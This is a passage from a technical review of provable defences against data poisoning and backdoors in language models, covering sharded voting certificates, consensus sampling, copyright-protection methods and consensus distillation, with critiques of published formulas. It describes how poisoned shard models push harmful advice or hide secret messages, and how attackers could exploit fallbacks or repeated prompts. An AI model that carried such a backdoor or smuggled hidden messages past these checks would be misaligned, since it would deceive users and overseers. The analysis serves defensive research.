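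The run-off did much better, but part of its advantage may come from removing chance. The models sampled their votes at a temperature of 0.25, whereas the second round of Rezaei and colleagues' run-off compares scores without sampling. Suppose 20 identical models each give one token a probability of 55% and another 45%. Votes sampled at this temperature would split about 14 to 6, a margin that tolerates three poisoned shards. In the second round, all 20 models would prefer the first token.

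The results support this explanation. A run-off can't help when the models really are divided between the top two tokens, yet it protected every first token against one poisoned example for all three models. So the models were apparently not closely divided on any prompt. A plain vote in which each model chose its most probable token would be a useful comparison, because it might have provided much of the same benefit.

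### Shared text or separate answers

It is unclear which system the stability results describe. In their main text, Ghitu and Wicker use the shared process, in which all 20 models continue from each winning token, but their appendix mentions separate, stored answers. If the votes came from those answers, the certificates describe a system that takes the most common token at each position. Developers would be unlikely to use such a system, because its output might not form a sentence.

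The first-token figures are the same for both systems because all the models start from the same prompt, but the later figures could differ considerably. If two of the 20 models begin with "You" instead of "I", their separate answers may never match the others again. In the shared process, those two models would continue from "I" and could rejoin the majority at the second token. The reported lengths may therefore be too short for the shared process, but they are not a safe lower limit, because a model that continues from "I" could also vote for a close rival to the majority's token.

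Separate answers might also explain why some later parts of the responses looked safer than the openings. In a test with five-token phrases, the first two phrases were about as stable as in the token-by-token test, but the next few were much harder to change. Once a model has begun a stock refusal with "I am sorry, I can't", the next words are almost fixed, so even models writing separately produce the same text. An attacker then has trouble changing the refusal, but that is little use to a user who asked a harmless question.

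### Ruling out a harmful text

The validity tests used the same data and models, at a temperature of 0.15. For each prompt, the text to rule out was the helpful but possibly unsafe response from the dataset. Ghitu and Wicker report that OLMo was safe for an average of 20.78 tokens of that text with one poisoned example and 9.21 tokens with nine. The share of prompts for which the attacker could not get that text's first token elected fell from 100% with one poisoned example to 54.78% with nine.

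Validity usually exceeds stability. For OLMo and Gemma, the reported share of safe first tokens is 100% at both one and three poisoned examples. This is surprisingly high, because unsafe and ordinary responses often begin with the same word, such as "I". When they do, the attacker needs no poisoned examples to make that word win the vote, so its radius is zero.

The formula for the radius in the paper's appendix might explain this. As printed, it includes the votes that the harmful token had before the attack. If the experiments didn't subtract those votes, they overstated the protection wherever the harmful token already had some.

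The average of 20 safe tokens is also surprising. An attacker needs no poisoned data to get predictable words such as "with" after "mix bleach", so an unbroken run of 20 safe tokens should be rare. Ghitu and Wicker describe their measure as the length before an attacker can induce the harmful text, but their printed formula uses the last safe position instead of the end of the first safe run. That position can easily come after 20 tokens even if many earlier tokens are unsafe.

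### A guarantee for many prompts at once

All the figures so far are for an attacker who can choose new poison for each prompt. In practice, the attacker has the same poisoned shards for every prompt, and shards that can change one answer may be useless for changing another.

A collective guarantee uses this limit to give the minimum share of a set of prompts that must survive any single attack within the budget. Chen, Li and colleagues (2022) introduced such a guarantee for voting classifiers in *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning*. They search for the attack that changes the most predictions, then subtract the number changed from the total.

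The collective guarantee improved moderately on separate certificates. On a dataset about electricity prices, with one of 20 classifiers poisoned, separate certificates left 142 of 10,000 predictions open to attack. The collective guarantee reduced this to 85, and this 40% drop was the largest in Chen and colleagues' main experiments. On CIFAR-10, with 50 classifiers and an attacker able to poison a quarter of them, the drop was 10%. They explain that the benefit generally shrinks as the attacker can poison more classifiers, because there are many more combinations to choose from and one is likely to change most of the vulnerable predictions.

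Finding the worst attack takes too long for large test sets, so they also split the test set into batches, solve the problem for each batch, and add up the results. The resulting guarantee is conservative because it assumes the attacker can choose different poison for each batch. Ghitu and Wicker adapted the method to text, with batches of 100 prompts.

The gains in stability were modest, as in the earlier work. The share of safe first tokens rose from 66.22% to 72.85% for Gemma at three poisoned examples, and from 45.54% to 46.28% for OLMo at nine. A few collective figures are slightly lower than the separate ones, which shouldn't happen on the same prompts. The collective percentages correspond to whole batches totaling 700 or 800 prompts, so the two sets of prompts probably differed a little.

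The reported gains for validity are very large. The table shows the share of prompts on which nine poisoned examples could not make the first token of the harmful text win the vote, and the average number of safe tokens.

| Model | First token, separate | First token, collective | Safe tokens, separate | Safe tokens, collective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 54.78% | 99.00% | 9.21 | 22.85 |
| Gemma2-2B | 26.19% | 95.50% | 8.19 | 21.52 |
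| Qwen1.5-4B | 38.61% | 92.59% | 8.56 | 21.16 |

Even if these figures are right, they don't guarantee that a particular prompt is safe. A collective figure of 99% means that no single attack with nine poisoned examples can affect more than one prompt in a hundred, but the attacker can choose which prompts to target. An attacker who cares only about the answer to one medical question can devote all nine examples to it, so the relevant guarantee for that question is its separate certificate.

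Ghitu and Wicker also propose the collective guarantee for conversations. If a user receives dangerous advice and asks "Are you sure?", the attack has to succeed in the second answer as well. This helps only if the user asks before acting. The clean models also answer the second question with the bad advice already in the conversation, which could make them more likely to support it. The votes would have to come from a conversation that includes that advice.

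### Errors in the printed program

Ghitu and Wicker compute the collective guarantee with an integer program, an optimization problem whose variables are whole numbers. The program counts an answer as changed when the poisoned shards can erase the winner's lead over a rival. Poisoning a shard can reduce that lead by two votes if the shard voted for the winner, by one if it voted for a third token, and by none if it already voted for the rival.

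The optimization program as printed contradicts this description. It sets an unreachable threshold for shards that don't vote for the rival, so the attacker can use only shards that already vote for it. The paper's proof describes the opposite. The program also maximizes the share of prompts that the attacker can change, while the theorem treats the result as the share that the attacker can't change.

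The stability version has another gap, because it considers only the runner-up as a possible new winner. This is enough for one prompt, where the attacker can pick the best shards to poison, but not when the attacker must use the same shards for many prompts. Suppose seven shards vote 3, 2 and 2 for A, B and C. If the attacker has poisoned the two shards that vote for B, those shards can't give B any more votes, but they can switch to C, which then wins 4 to 3. The original program of Chen and colleagues avoids this problem by checking every label.

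A corrected version sets $a_j = 1$ if shard $j$ is poisoned and 0 otherwise. For prompt $i$, let $c_i$ be the winning token, $V_i(c)$ the number of votes for token $c$, and $w_{ij}(c)$ the number of votes by which shard $j$ can close the lead over $c$, which is 2, 1 or 0 as above. The guaranteed share of unchanged answers is

$$1-\max_{\sum_j a_j \le k}\; \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\Big[\text{for some } c\neq c_i:\; \sum_j a_j\, w_{ij}(c) \,\ge\, V_i(c_i)-V_i(c)+e_i(c)\Big],$$

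where $e_i(c)$ is 1 if a tie goes to the winner and 0 if it goes to $c$.

For validity, every poisoned shard should vote for the harmful token $t_i$. The attack on prompt $i$ then succeeds if, for every other token $c$,

$$V_i(t_i)+\sum_j a_j\,\mathbb{1}[f_j(x_i)\ne t_i] \;>\; V_i(c)-\sum_j a_j\,\mathbb{1}[f_j(x_i)=c],$$

where $f_j(x_i)$ is the token that shard $j$ originally voted for. (If ties go to the harmful token, equality is enough.) The guaranteed share is again one minus the largest share of prompts on which a single attack can succeed.

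The stability results can't have come from the program printed in the paper, so the code presumably differed. On 70% of the OLMo prompts, the first token was safe against five poisoned examples, which requires a lead of at least ten votes. The runner-up then had at most five votes, and in the printed program the attacker can use only those votes. That program would have counted all these prompts as safe at every budget, but the reported safe share at nine poisoned examples is 46%.

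The validity results are more doubtful. On 17% of the OLMo prompts, the separate certificates did not rule out an attack with seven poisoned shards. The formula rounds down, so some of these attacks may need eight. An attacker with nine has at least one more than needed, so many sets of nine would work. For example, if 15 models vote for one token and the other five vote for different harmless tokens, the attack succeeds when at least seven of the nine poisoned shards belong to the 15, which is true of about 60% of all possible sets of nine. Across all possible splits of the 20 votes where eight poisoned shards are enough, this proportion is at least 57%.

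The average set of nine therefore succeeds on at least 57% of these prompts, or about 10% of all prompts, and the best set does at least as well. The collective guarantee for OLMo could then be at most about 90%, but the reported figure is 99%. For Gemma, the limit is about 80% and the reported figure is 95.5%. Small differences between the two sets of prompts could not explain gaps this large.

Swapped cases in the validity code would produce this pattern. The program would then let the attacker use only shards that already voted for the harmful token. Often there would be none, so it would count almost every prompt as safe. This is one possible explanation, and the published figures can't confirm it.

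Anyone with the stored votes could settle the question quickly with a short program that tries all 167,960 ways to choose nine of the 20 shards on each batch, without an optimization solver. As of October 2026, no one appears to have published such a check or an independent replication of either experiment.

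## Combining output probabilities over long responses

A vote uses only each model's choice, so a model that gives "water" a probability of 51% counts the same as one that gives it 99%. If 20 models write the same advice in 20 different wordings, a vote shows no agreement. But a program can also compute the probability that a language model assigns to a response it didn't write, by multiplying the probabilities the model gives to the successive tokens. If all 20 models give one of those wordings a similar probability, they agree in a way that a vote can't detect.

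Systems that combine probabilities can offer a limit on the probability of a harmful response, but not stability, because they usually draw their responses at random. How good that limit is depends on the rule for combining the probabilities and on whether the system applies the rule to each token or to the whole response.

### Averaging

The simplest system picks one shard model at random for each response and uses it to generate the whole text. The probability of a given response is then the average of the probabilities that the shard models assign to it. If one of 20 models always writes the attacker's sentence and the others never do, the system writes it in 5% of responses.

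Averaging at each token can do much better. Suppose the attacker's sentence has ten tokens. The 19 clean models give almost no probability to each of the first three, but once those are in place they continue with a probability of 0.9 per token. The average is then about 0.05 for each of the first three tokens and $0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.9 = 0.905$ for each of the other seven, so the sentence appears with probability

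$$0.05^3 \times 0.905^7 \approx 0.00006,$$

or about 6 times in 100,000.

The improvement comes from the three tokens to which the clean models assign low probability, since the poisoned model's choice has about a 1-in-20 chance of being selected each time and must be selected all three times. If the clean models assign low probability to only the first token, as when "Sure" replaces "Sorry", the sentence appears about 2% of the time. With nine poisoned models out of 20, the original sentence appears about 6% of the time.

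Averaging reduces a poisoned model's influence but never eliminates it. Narang and colleagues point out that if one of two models has learned to assign a token a higher probability and the other hasn't, the average keeps half of the increase.

### The minimum at each token

A stricter rule gives each token the smallest probability that any model assigns to it. These minimums usually sum to less than one, so the system divides them by their sum, $Z$, to get probabilities. $Z$ is the probability mass the models share, which is 1 for identical models and 0 for models that have no possible output in common.

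Suppose the response so far is "mix bleach with". A clean model assigns "water" a probability of 0.9 and "ammonia" 0.001, while a poisoned one assigns "water" 0.09 and "ammonia" 0.9. The minimums are 0.09 for "water" and 0.001 for "ammonia". If the minimums for all the other tokens add up to 0.01, $Z$ is 0.101, and "ammonia" has a final probability of about 1%. Averaging the two models' probabilities would have given it 45%.

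Still, 1% is about ten times the clean model's 0.1%. Dividing by $Z$ can multiply a clean model's probability by up to $1/Z$, and an attacker can make $Z$ very small. If the poisoned model gives "ammonia" all of its probability, the minimum for every other token is zero, so after rescaling the system chooses "ammonia" every time. Adding more clean models wouldn't help, because the minimum for every other token would still be zero.

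Rescaling can also make a response far more likely than under a safe model when no model behaves so strangely. Suppose every token in a response is either A or B. At each position, a safe model gives A a probability of 0.6 and B 0.4, and a second model reverses these probabilities. Both minimums are 0.4, so $Z$ is 0.8, and rescaling gives each token a probability of 0.5. B is now 1.25 times as likely as under the safe model. These factors multiply across tokens, so a response of 100 Bs is $1.25^{100}$, or about 5 billion, times as likely.

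A response of 100 Bs remains extremely unlikely, but the same effect changes the odds of responses that do occur. Suppose a response is harmful if it contains at least 60 Bs. The safe model writes such a response about 4 times in 100,000, and the combined system almost 3 times in 100.

The system could avoid rescaling by abstaining with probability $1-Z$ at each token. But it would have an 80% chance of continuing at each token, so it would complete a 100-token response about twice in ten billion attempts.

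The two models' distributions over complete responses overlap much more than these figures suggest. The safe model writes 40 Bs on average and the other model writes 60, but both sometimes write about 50, and they give such a response similar probabilities. Summing the smaller of the two probabilities over all complete responses gives an overlap of about 0.04. This makes it practical to look for agreement on the whole response and to abstain when there is none.

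### The median

With more than two models, the minimum gives any one of them too much influence. Kalai and colleagues start instead from the median of the probabilities that the models assign to a complete response. If two of three models are safe and give a response probabilities of 0.010 and 0.012, the median is between those values, whatever probability the third model assigns.

The same holds whenever a majority of the models are safe. Let $G$ be the set of safe models, and let $\Delta(G)$ be their overlap on complete responses. The median for any response is at least the smallest probability among the safe models and at most the largest. The medians of all responses therefore sum to at least $\Delta(G)$, and the largest safe probability is no more than the sum of the safe ones. After rescaling, the probability of any set $U$ of unsafe responses is at most

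$$\frac{1}{\Delta(G)} \sum_{i \in G} p_i(U),$$

where $p_i(U)$ is the probability that model $i$ writes a response in $U$.

If two safe models each have a one-in-a-million risk and overlap by 0.2, the limit is 1 in 100,000. But no one knows an efficient way to draw responses from this distribution. A direct calculation would require summing the medians over every possible response.

### Consensus sampling

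Consensus sampling, the method of Kalai and colleagues, avoids that sum by drawing a response and then deciding whether to keep it. The developer chooses $s$, the number of the $S$ models that they assume to be safe, and $R$, the number of attempts. For each attempt the system does the following:

1. It picks one of the $S$ models at random and has it write a complete response $y$.
2. It computes the probability that each model gives to $y$ and sorts these from smallest to largest, $p_{(1)}(y) \le \dots \le p_{(S)}(y)$.
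3. It returns $y$ with probability
$$\frac{\frac{1}{s}\sum_{i=1}^{s} p_{(i)}(y)}{\frac{1}{S}\sum_{i=1}^{S} p_{(i)}(y)},$$
and otherwise discards it.

If the system discards all $R$ responses, it abstains.

The acceptance probability is the average of the $s$ smallest probabilities divided by the average of all of them. With three models and $s = 2$, a response to which the models assign probabilities of 0.010, 0.011 and 0.012 has a 95% chance of acceptance. If they instead assign one in a billion, one in a billion and 0.5, the chance is about 6 in a billion.

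The table applies several rules to the example with tokens A and B. For consensus sampling, $s$ is 1 and $R$ is 100.

| Rule | Chance of at least 60 Bs | Largest increase over the safe model for any response | Abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe model alone | 0.004% | none | never |
| One model chosen at random per response | 27% | $2 \times 10^{17}$ times | never |
| Average or minimum at each token | 2.8% | 5 billion times | never |
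| Consensus sampling | 0.1% | 23 times | 1.1% |

The theorem guarantees only that the increase is at most a factor of $R = 100$. The actual increase is smaller because it also can't exceed one divided by the overlap, and that limit is about 23 here. The system makes about 23 attempts on average before it returns a response or gives up, so it is much slower than a single model.

### Why the risk has a limit

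The proof is short. In a single attempt, the system draws $y$ with a probability equal to the average over all $S$ models. It then accepts $y$ with the ratio above, whose denominator is the same average. The two cancel, so the probability of drawing and accepting $y$ is exactly

$$\frac{1}{s}\sum_{i=1}^{s} p_{(i)}(y).$$

For each response, the average of the $s$ smallest probabilities can't exceed the average over any particular $s$ models, including the safest ones. Summing over all unsafe responses, we find that the risk of one attempt returning an unsafe response is at most the average risk of the safest $s$ models. With $R$ attempts, the risk is at most $R$ times that average.

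The developer doesn't need to know which models are safe, but the safe models' risk has to be well below $1/R$ for the limit to be useful.

Kalai and colleagues also prove that consensus sampling produces responses with the same probabilities as a procedure that first draws $R$ responses from the safe models alone, and then either selects one of them or abstains. The bad models can influence only that last choice, so at worst they select the most harmful of the $R$ responses. This limits the extra information that bad models can hide in one response to $\log_2(R+1)$ bits, or about 6.7 bits when $R$ is 100.

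The paper also proves that, for any set of model probabilities, no other rule improves on this tradeoff. A rule that abstains less often must allow a larger worst-case increase in risk.

### When the system returns an answer

The system abstains with probability $(1-Z)^R$, where $Z$ is now the chance that a single attempt succeeds. Bad models can lower $Z$ by giving zero probability to any response the safe models would write. If at least $s$ models do this, the $s$ smallest probabilities for each such response are zero, and the system never accepts it. In the example with tokens A and B, where $s$ is 1, a single bad model could force the system to abstain.

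With a safe majority, that is, $s > S/2$, Kalai and colleagues prove that the probability of abstention is at most

$$\left(1-\frac{\Delta^*}{s}\right)^R,$$

where $\Delta^*$ is the largest overlap among any $S-s+1$ of the safe models. For three models, two of them safe with an overlap of 0.2, this is $0.9^R$. Reducing abstention below 10% takes 22 attempts, and below 1% takes 44.

The proof uses the $s$-th smallest probability for each response. Only $S-s$ models rank above it, so any group of $S-s+1$ models includes at least one whose probability is no greater than the $s$-th smallest. If every model in the group is safe, the $s$-th smallest probability is at least the smallest probability in the group. The safe models can contain a group of that size only if they are a majority.

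Up to $S-s$ bad models, whatever they do, cannot raise the risk above $R$ times the average risk of the safe ones. To guarantee an answer, the developer also needs a majority of the models to be safe and enough of those safe models to overlap.

If $s$ is 1, the limit on risk holds as long as at least one of the 20 models is safe. Voting tolerates at most about half as many bad models, because it has to choose an answer, whereas consensus sampling can abstain. But if more than $S-s$ models are bad, the safest $s$ include at least one bad model, whose risk may be close to 100%, and the guarantee becomes useless.

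### From safe models to poisoned examples

Kalai and colleagues assume that a certain number of models are safe and don't consider how the others became unsafe. Their theorem doesn't include the number of poisoned examples, but if each model is trained on its own disjoint shard of the data, each poisoned example can affect at most one model.

Using the poisoning budget of Ghitu and Wicker, suppose the attacker inserts or deletes at most $k$ training examples. These reach at most $k$ shards, so at least $S-k$ shard models are exactly the ones that clean data would have produced. The developer can set $s = S-k$. If $r$ is the average probability of a harmful response among the untouched shard models, then

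$$\Pr[\text{harmful response}] \le R \cdot r.$$

With 20 shards and at most four poisoned examples, $s$ is 16. If the clean shard models give dangerous cleaning advice once in a million responses and $R$ is 100, the system gives it at most once in 10,000 responses.

The theorem guarantees a low abstention rate only if at least one group of five among the 16 clean models overlaps. If that group's overlap is 0.3, the theorem limits abstention to 15% with 100 attempts and to 1% with 250. These limits are conservative. If all 16 clean models were identical and the other four assigned zero probability to the clean models' responses, each attempt would succeed 75% of the time, but the theorem guarantees a success rate of only 6% per attempt.

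The developer can compute a vote's certificate from the lead, but the limit here depends on $r$, the risk of the clean models, and the developer doesn't know which models are clean. They have to estimate $r$, for example by testing all the shard models for harmful responses. A test without the trigger would show how often the clean models cause harm on ordinary prompts, but their risk on triggered prompts could be different.

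### Origins in copyright protection

Consensus sampling developed from a method for preventing generative models from copying protected works. Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, split the training data into two disjoint parts and train a model on each. If a protected work appears in only one example, one of the models was trained without it. The combined model gives each response the smaller of the two models' probabilities, divided by the overlap $Z$ between their distributions.

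The combined model is at most $1/Z$ times as likely to reproduce any protected work as the model trained without that work. Vyas and colleagues measure this factor in bits, where each bit is a doubling. They call a model near access-free if the number of bits is small for every work and prompt.

For example, two models might each recite a different memorized text half of the time and otherwise produce the same ordinary responses. Neither can recite the other's text, so the minimum of their probabilities is zero for both texts, and the combined model produces only ordinary responses.

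If a work may appear in up to $m$ examples, Vyas and colleagues use $m+1$ shards, so at least one shard doesn't contain it. Likewise, if an attacker inserts the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues used for their backdoor, at least one of 251 shards stays clean. A majority vote would need 501 shards. But the output must have some probability under all 251 models, so an attacker who controls one of them can block an output by making its probability zero under that model. Vyas and colleagues didn't face this problem, because training on a copyrighted book doesn't make a model give all other text zero probability.

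Another version keeps a model trained on all the data, which would normally be better than a model trained on one shard. The system draws a response from this full model and compares its probability under the full model with its probability under each shard model. If the full model gives the response a much higher probability than at least one shard model does, the system discards it and draws another. The full model may have learned from every poisoned example, but the comparison limits how often the system returns a response to which some shard model gives a very low probability.

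### How much language models overlap

Vyas and colleagues tested their method on language models trained on disjoint parts of C4, a large collection of web text. They took the minimum of the models' probabilities at each token and measured the average value of $\log_2(1/Z)$, the largest possible increase, in bits.

| Model size | Average limit on the increase, per token | Average entropy, per token | Prediction loss of the separate models | Prediction loss of the combined model |
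|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million parameters | 0.508 bits | 3.637 bits | 3.87 | 3.78 |
| 350 million parameters | 0.228 bits | 3.225 bits | 3.20 | 3.16 |

The combined models predicted text slightly better than the separate ones, so taking the minimum didn't harm their general quality. The larger models also overlapped more, with about 85% overlap per token in typical contexts, compared with 70% for the smaller ones.

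Over 100 tokens, however, 0.228 bits per token adds up to about 23 bits, a factor of seven million. This may be acceptable for copying, because a typical passage of 100 tokens has about 320 bits of entropy, so a model that never saw it would reproduce it by chance about once in $2^{320}$ attempts. Even seven million times that probability is negligible. But a clean model might give harmful advice once in a million responses, and a factor of seven million would remove all the protection.

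Kalai and colleagues cite these experiments as evidence that even harmless language models may overlap very little. But the per-token figures don't show how small the overlap is on complete responses, because multiplying them gives only a lower limit, which can be far below the true overlap. In the example with tokens A and B, multiplying the per-token overlap of 0.8 over 100 tokens gives two in ten billion, while the true overlap on complete responses is 0.04.

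The overlap on complete responses also shrinks with length, though more slowly. At 500 tokens in the same example, it falls to about 6 in a million, and a system allowed 100 attempts would abstain more than 99.9% of the time. Real models may do better because their choices aren't independent. In an example from Kalai and colleagues, two models may tend to use different punctuation conventions, but a good model will probably continue with whichever one the first half of a response uses.

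Some differences between models can immediately eliminate the overlap in their output probabilities. Narang and colleagues tested consensus sampling on two models that had each learned to begin almost every response with a particular word, different for each model, and it abstained on every request. Their method instead compares the models at each token, using either the minimum of their probabilities or a variant that keeps only the changes from the starting model that all the models share.

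### Tests on images and artificial data

Most experiments with these methods use images or artificial data. Vyas and colleagues trained diffusion models, which generate an image by removing noise in many small steps. They added many copies of two extra images to CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs. The copies made up about 2% of the training data, and a model trained on all the data often reproduced the two images.

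The researchers then split the data in two, with all copies of one image in one half and all copies of the second image in the other. They sampled images from the model trained on all the data and discarded any whose probability under that model was more than $2^{500}$ times its probability under at least one of the models trained on a single half. This removed 3.5% of the images. None of 2,000 images from the resulting system was a copy.

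The guarantee is very weak, since it allows the probability of an image to grow by a factor of about $2^{501}$. Vyas and colleagues argue that it could still be meaningful for exact copies, because the chance of producing a given image by accident is around $2^{-7680}$, which would remain tiny even after such an increase. The guarantee wouldn't help against a harmful kind of image that clean models sometimes produce. The filter worked in practice because comparing probabilities clearly separated the copies from the other images, but an attacker might be able to avoid this separation.

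In the 2026 revision of their paper, Kalai and colleagues added two experiments with hidden messages. The first uses random 64-bit strings from three sources. One safe source gives 0 and 1 equal probability, and the other gives each bit a 52% chance of being 1. The unsafe source hides a message of 1 to 16 bits at secret positions and fills the rest at random. A string counts as unsafe if it contains the message, even by chance.

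In 20,000 trials per setting, consensus sampling suppressed long messages more strongly than short ones. The theorem predicts this because its limit depends on how often the safe sources produce a message. A safe source's output contains a given one-bit message half of the time, so the system has little basis for rejecting it, but contains a given 16-bit message only once in 65,536 strings. The two safe sources overlap by about 0.87, so by the formula the system should abstain at most 56% of the time with one attempt and 6% with five.

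The second experiment used Janus-Pro-7B, a model that generates images as sequences of tokens. For each of 30 prompts, two sources generated ordinary images and a third hid a made-up 20-digit credit card number in its images. These images looked normal, but a program with the secret key recovered the number from all 150 of them. Picking a source at random would return an image with a hidden number a third of the time.

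| Attempts ($R$) | Abstained | Returned an image with a hidden number |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 0 of 30 |
| 2 | 23% | 0 of 30 |
| 3 | 10% | 0 of 30 |
| 4 | 0% | 0 of 30 |

Kalai and colleagues call this a sanity check, and the test was easy in two ways. The unsafe source gave its own image a probability of one, while the ordinary sources gave that image almost none. The two ordinary sources were also the same model, so they overlapped completely, whereas two shard models trained on different data would overlap less. Even with complete overlap, the formula predicts abstention rates of 50%, 25%, 12.5% and 6% for one to four attempts, so the 0% observed with four attempts was probably luck in a sample of 30.

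The experiment shows why probabilities can be more useful than inspecting the output. Nothing in the image reveals the number, but the ordinary model would almost never have generated that exact image. The comparison requires each model's true probabilities, which a developer who trains and runs all the shard models can compute directly.

### Raising the overlap

Consensus sampling is most promising where few responses are possible. For a yes-or-no question, overlap means agreement on the probabilities of yes and no. Kalai and colleagues also suggest using it for chemical formulas and factual identifications. It would also suit choosing a software tool.

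One proposal for longer text is to steer all the models towards one standard distribution of responses, which could come from a small model that probably can't hide harmful content. The larger models would supply short hints, and the small model would write the response. The larger models could also check whether the result is acceptable, or developers could train them to stay close to the small model while meeting other requirements. No experiments accompany these proposals. Poison could also enter through the hints, so the system would need a safe way to combine those as well.

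Another option is to use one model with different instructions. This keeps the overlap high, but a backdoor in the shared weights would affect every version. Shard models fine-tuned from the same starting model are a compromise, since they differ only in what they learned from their own shards.

Vyas and colleagues made their diffusion models more similar by training each one with the same random noise. This doesn't weaken the guarantee, because the noise doesn't depend on the training images. Fine-tuning shard models with the same random choices might have a similar effect.

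The overlap also depends on the temperature. If one model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.7 and 0.3, the models overlap by 0.8. At a temperature of 0.25, the overlap rises to 0.97 because both models give the first token the higher probability. In the example with tokens A and B, where the models differ on which token is more probable, the same change lowers the overlap from 0.8 to 0.33. A low temperature therefore helps only if the models mostly agree on the most probable token.

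Kalai and colleagues also consider multiplying the acceptance probability by $2^L$ (up to a maximum of one), which makes abstention much rarer but raises the limit on risk by the same factor. They argue that this may be reasonable when attackers don't know the other models' probabilities and so can't exploit the worst case. However, an attacker who poisons public training data often knows the starting model and could use it to estimate those probabilities.

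### Forcing an answer

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* reports that consensus sampling abstained in 72% to 83% of simulated runs, depending on the setting. It also proposes a version that never abstains and instead chooses among the rejected responses if every attempt fails. The paper calls the added risk negligible because this choice is rarely needed when enough attempts are allowed.

That depends on the overlap. If each attempt has a 6 in a million chance of success, 100 attempts will almost always all fail, and nearly every response will come from the fallback procedure. The paper gives no useful limit on the risk of that procedure.

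The fallback could even favour the attacker. As printed, it collects up to $s$ of the rejected responses with the best acceptance probabilities, then returns the one with the largest total probability among the $S-s$ models that assign it the highest probabilities. If $R$ is no larger than $s$, every rejected response is a candidate. Suppose one of 20 models gives a harmful response a probability of one, and the system makes ten attempts with $s = 11$. The system will draw this response at least once in 40% of cases. If it does and all ten attempts are rejected, the fallback will return the harmful response, because the clean models spread their probability over a huge number of responses. Sampling from a single model chosen at random would return it only 5% of the time.

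### Repeated queries

The guarantee applies to each response separately, so the risk grows with use. If each response has a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing dangerous advice, the chance that at least one of 10,000 responses contains it is about 63%. The limit on hidden information also adds up across responses. With a limit of 6.7 bits per response, the theorem does not rule out the bad models revealing the 67-bit credit card number over 11 responses.

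A user can also raise the risk by repeating a prompt until the system answers. This removes the limit on the number of attempts, so only the overlap still limits the increase in risk. In the example with 100 tokens, the risk increases by less than a factor of 23, but with 500 tokens it could increase by a factor of about 160,000. The developer could store the result for each prompt, including abstentions, and return it when the prompt is repeated, but a user could get around this by rewording the prompt.

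Research on copyright protection has examined users who deliberately repeat requests. *VA3* (2023) attacked an image generator protected by the filtering method of Vyas and colleagues. Requesting many images sharply raised the chance of getting a copyrighted one, especially with prompts designed for the attack. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) proves that a model can be near access-free and still enable exact copying, and notes that near access-freeness gives no guarantee against a user who sends many prompts.

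## Training one model on what several models agree on

Combining the predictions of 20 shard models takes 20 model runs for every token. A developer can avoid most of this computation through distillation, which trains one model, the student, on text generated by other models, the teachers. Once the student has learned the teachers' behaviour, only the student has to run.

Narang and colleagues propose a method called Multi-Source Consensus Distillation, which treats each source's dataset as one shard. The developer does the following:

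1. Fine-tune one teacher on each source's data, always beginning from the same starting model.
2. Replace every response in the data with a new one that the teachers write together, using a rule that combines their predictions at each token.
3. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the starting model on the new responses.

In one experiment, four teachers and the starting model wrote 4,096 responses together, which took about as much computation as 20,480 responses from a single model. Each later response needs only the student instead of all five models, so after about 5,120 responses the student has saved as much computation as the five models used, not counting its own training.

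The method again assumes that the developer knows which source supplied each example, and that more sources teach the wanted behaviour than teach any single unwanted one.

### Why staying close to every teacher is not enough

A simpler approach would be to train the student on the pooled data and penalize it for differing from any teacher. Developers often measure the difference between two distributions $p$ and $q$ with the KL divergence, $\sum_v p(v)\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$, which is zero only when they are equal. Narang and colleagues prove that such a penalty averages the teachers' changes and that one teacher cannot block another's.

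For two teachers $\pi_A$ and $\pi_B$ predicting the next token, the student that minimizes the penalty alone is either the arithmetic mean of the teachers' distributions or their geometric mean, rescaled to sum to one. The order of the student and teacher distributions in the penalty's formula determines which.

Suppose the starting model gives "ammonia" a probability of 1%, teacher B leaves it there, and teacher A has learned to give it 81%. The arithmetic mean is 41%. The geometric mean is at least $\sqrt{0.81 \times 0.01}$, or 9%, because rescaling the probabilities to sum to 1 can only raise it. In both cases the student learns a large part of a change that only one source taught. The pooled data may push the student further, since that data includes the same source's examples.

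### Keeping only the changes that all teachers share

The plain minimum does let one teacher veto another's change, but rescaling can undo the veto when the teachers have little in common. Narang and colleagues therefore also define a base-relative minimum, which compares each teacher with the starting model $\pi_0$. Let $\Delta_i(v) = \pi_i(v) - \pi_0(v)$ be the change that teacher $i$ learned for token $v$. The token's score is

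$$s(v) = \begin{cases} \pi_0(v) + \min_i \Delta_i(v) & \text{if every teacher raised it,} \\ \pi_0(v) + \max_i \Delta_i(v) & \text{if every teacher lowered it,} \\ \pi_0(v) & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

and the system rescales the scores to sum to one. If all the teachers moved a token in the same direction, the rule keeps the smallest of their changes. Otherwise it goes back to the starting model.

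The table shows both rules choosing the word after "mix bleach with", when one of two teachers has learned from poisoned data.

| Next word | Starting model | Clean teacher | Poisoned teacher | Plain minimum, rescaled | Base-relative minimum, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "water" | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.02 | 40% | 75% |
| "cold" | 0.39 | 0.19 | 0.02 | 40% | 24% |
| "ammonia" | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.96 | 20% | 1% |

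For "ammonia", both rules produce a score of 0.01 before rescaling. Under the plain minimum, the poisoned teacher pulls the other two scores down to 0.02 each, so the total is only 0.05 and "ammonia" ends up with 20%. Under the base-relative minimum, "water" keeps its original 0.60 because the teachers disagree about it. Both teachers lowered "cold", so it falls only to the clean teacher's 0.19. The total is 0.80, and "ammonia" rises only to 1.25%.

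This holds more generally. A token's base-relative score always lies between the starting model's probability and that of any one teacher, including a clean one. The scores therefore sum to at least the overlap between the starting model and a clean teacher, and a poisoned teacher can't reduce that overlap. The final probability of a token is at most

$$\frac{\max\big(\pi_0(v),\, \pi_{\text{clean}}(v)\big)}{\text{overlap of } \pi_0 \text{ and } \pi_{\text{clean}}}.$$

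This limit holds as long as one teacher is clean, even if all the others are poisoned. But it is useful only if the starting model is trustworthy. It also applies to each token separately, so the permitted increase compounds over a long response.

A model trained with the base-relative rule also learns less. In an example from Narang and colleagues, one teacher raises a token's probability from 10% to 50% and another raises it from 10% to 38%, but the teachers share no other continuation. The plain minimum gives this token all of the probability, while the base-relative rule gives it 30% because the rule restores the alternatives on which the teachers disagree.

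### Benefits that some sources omit or word differently

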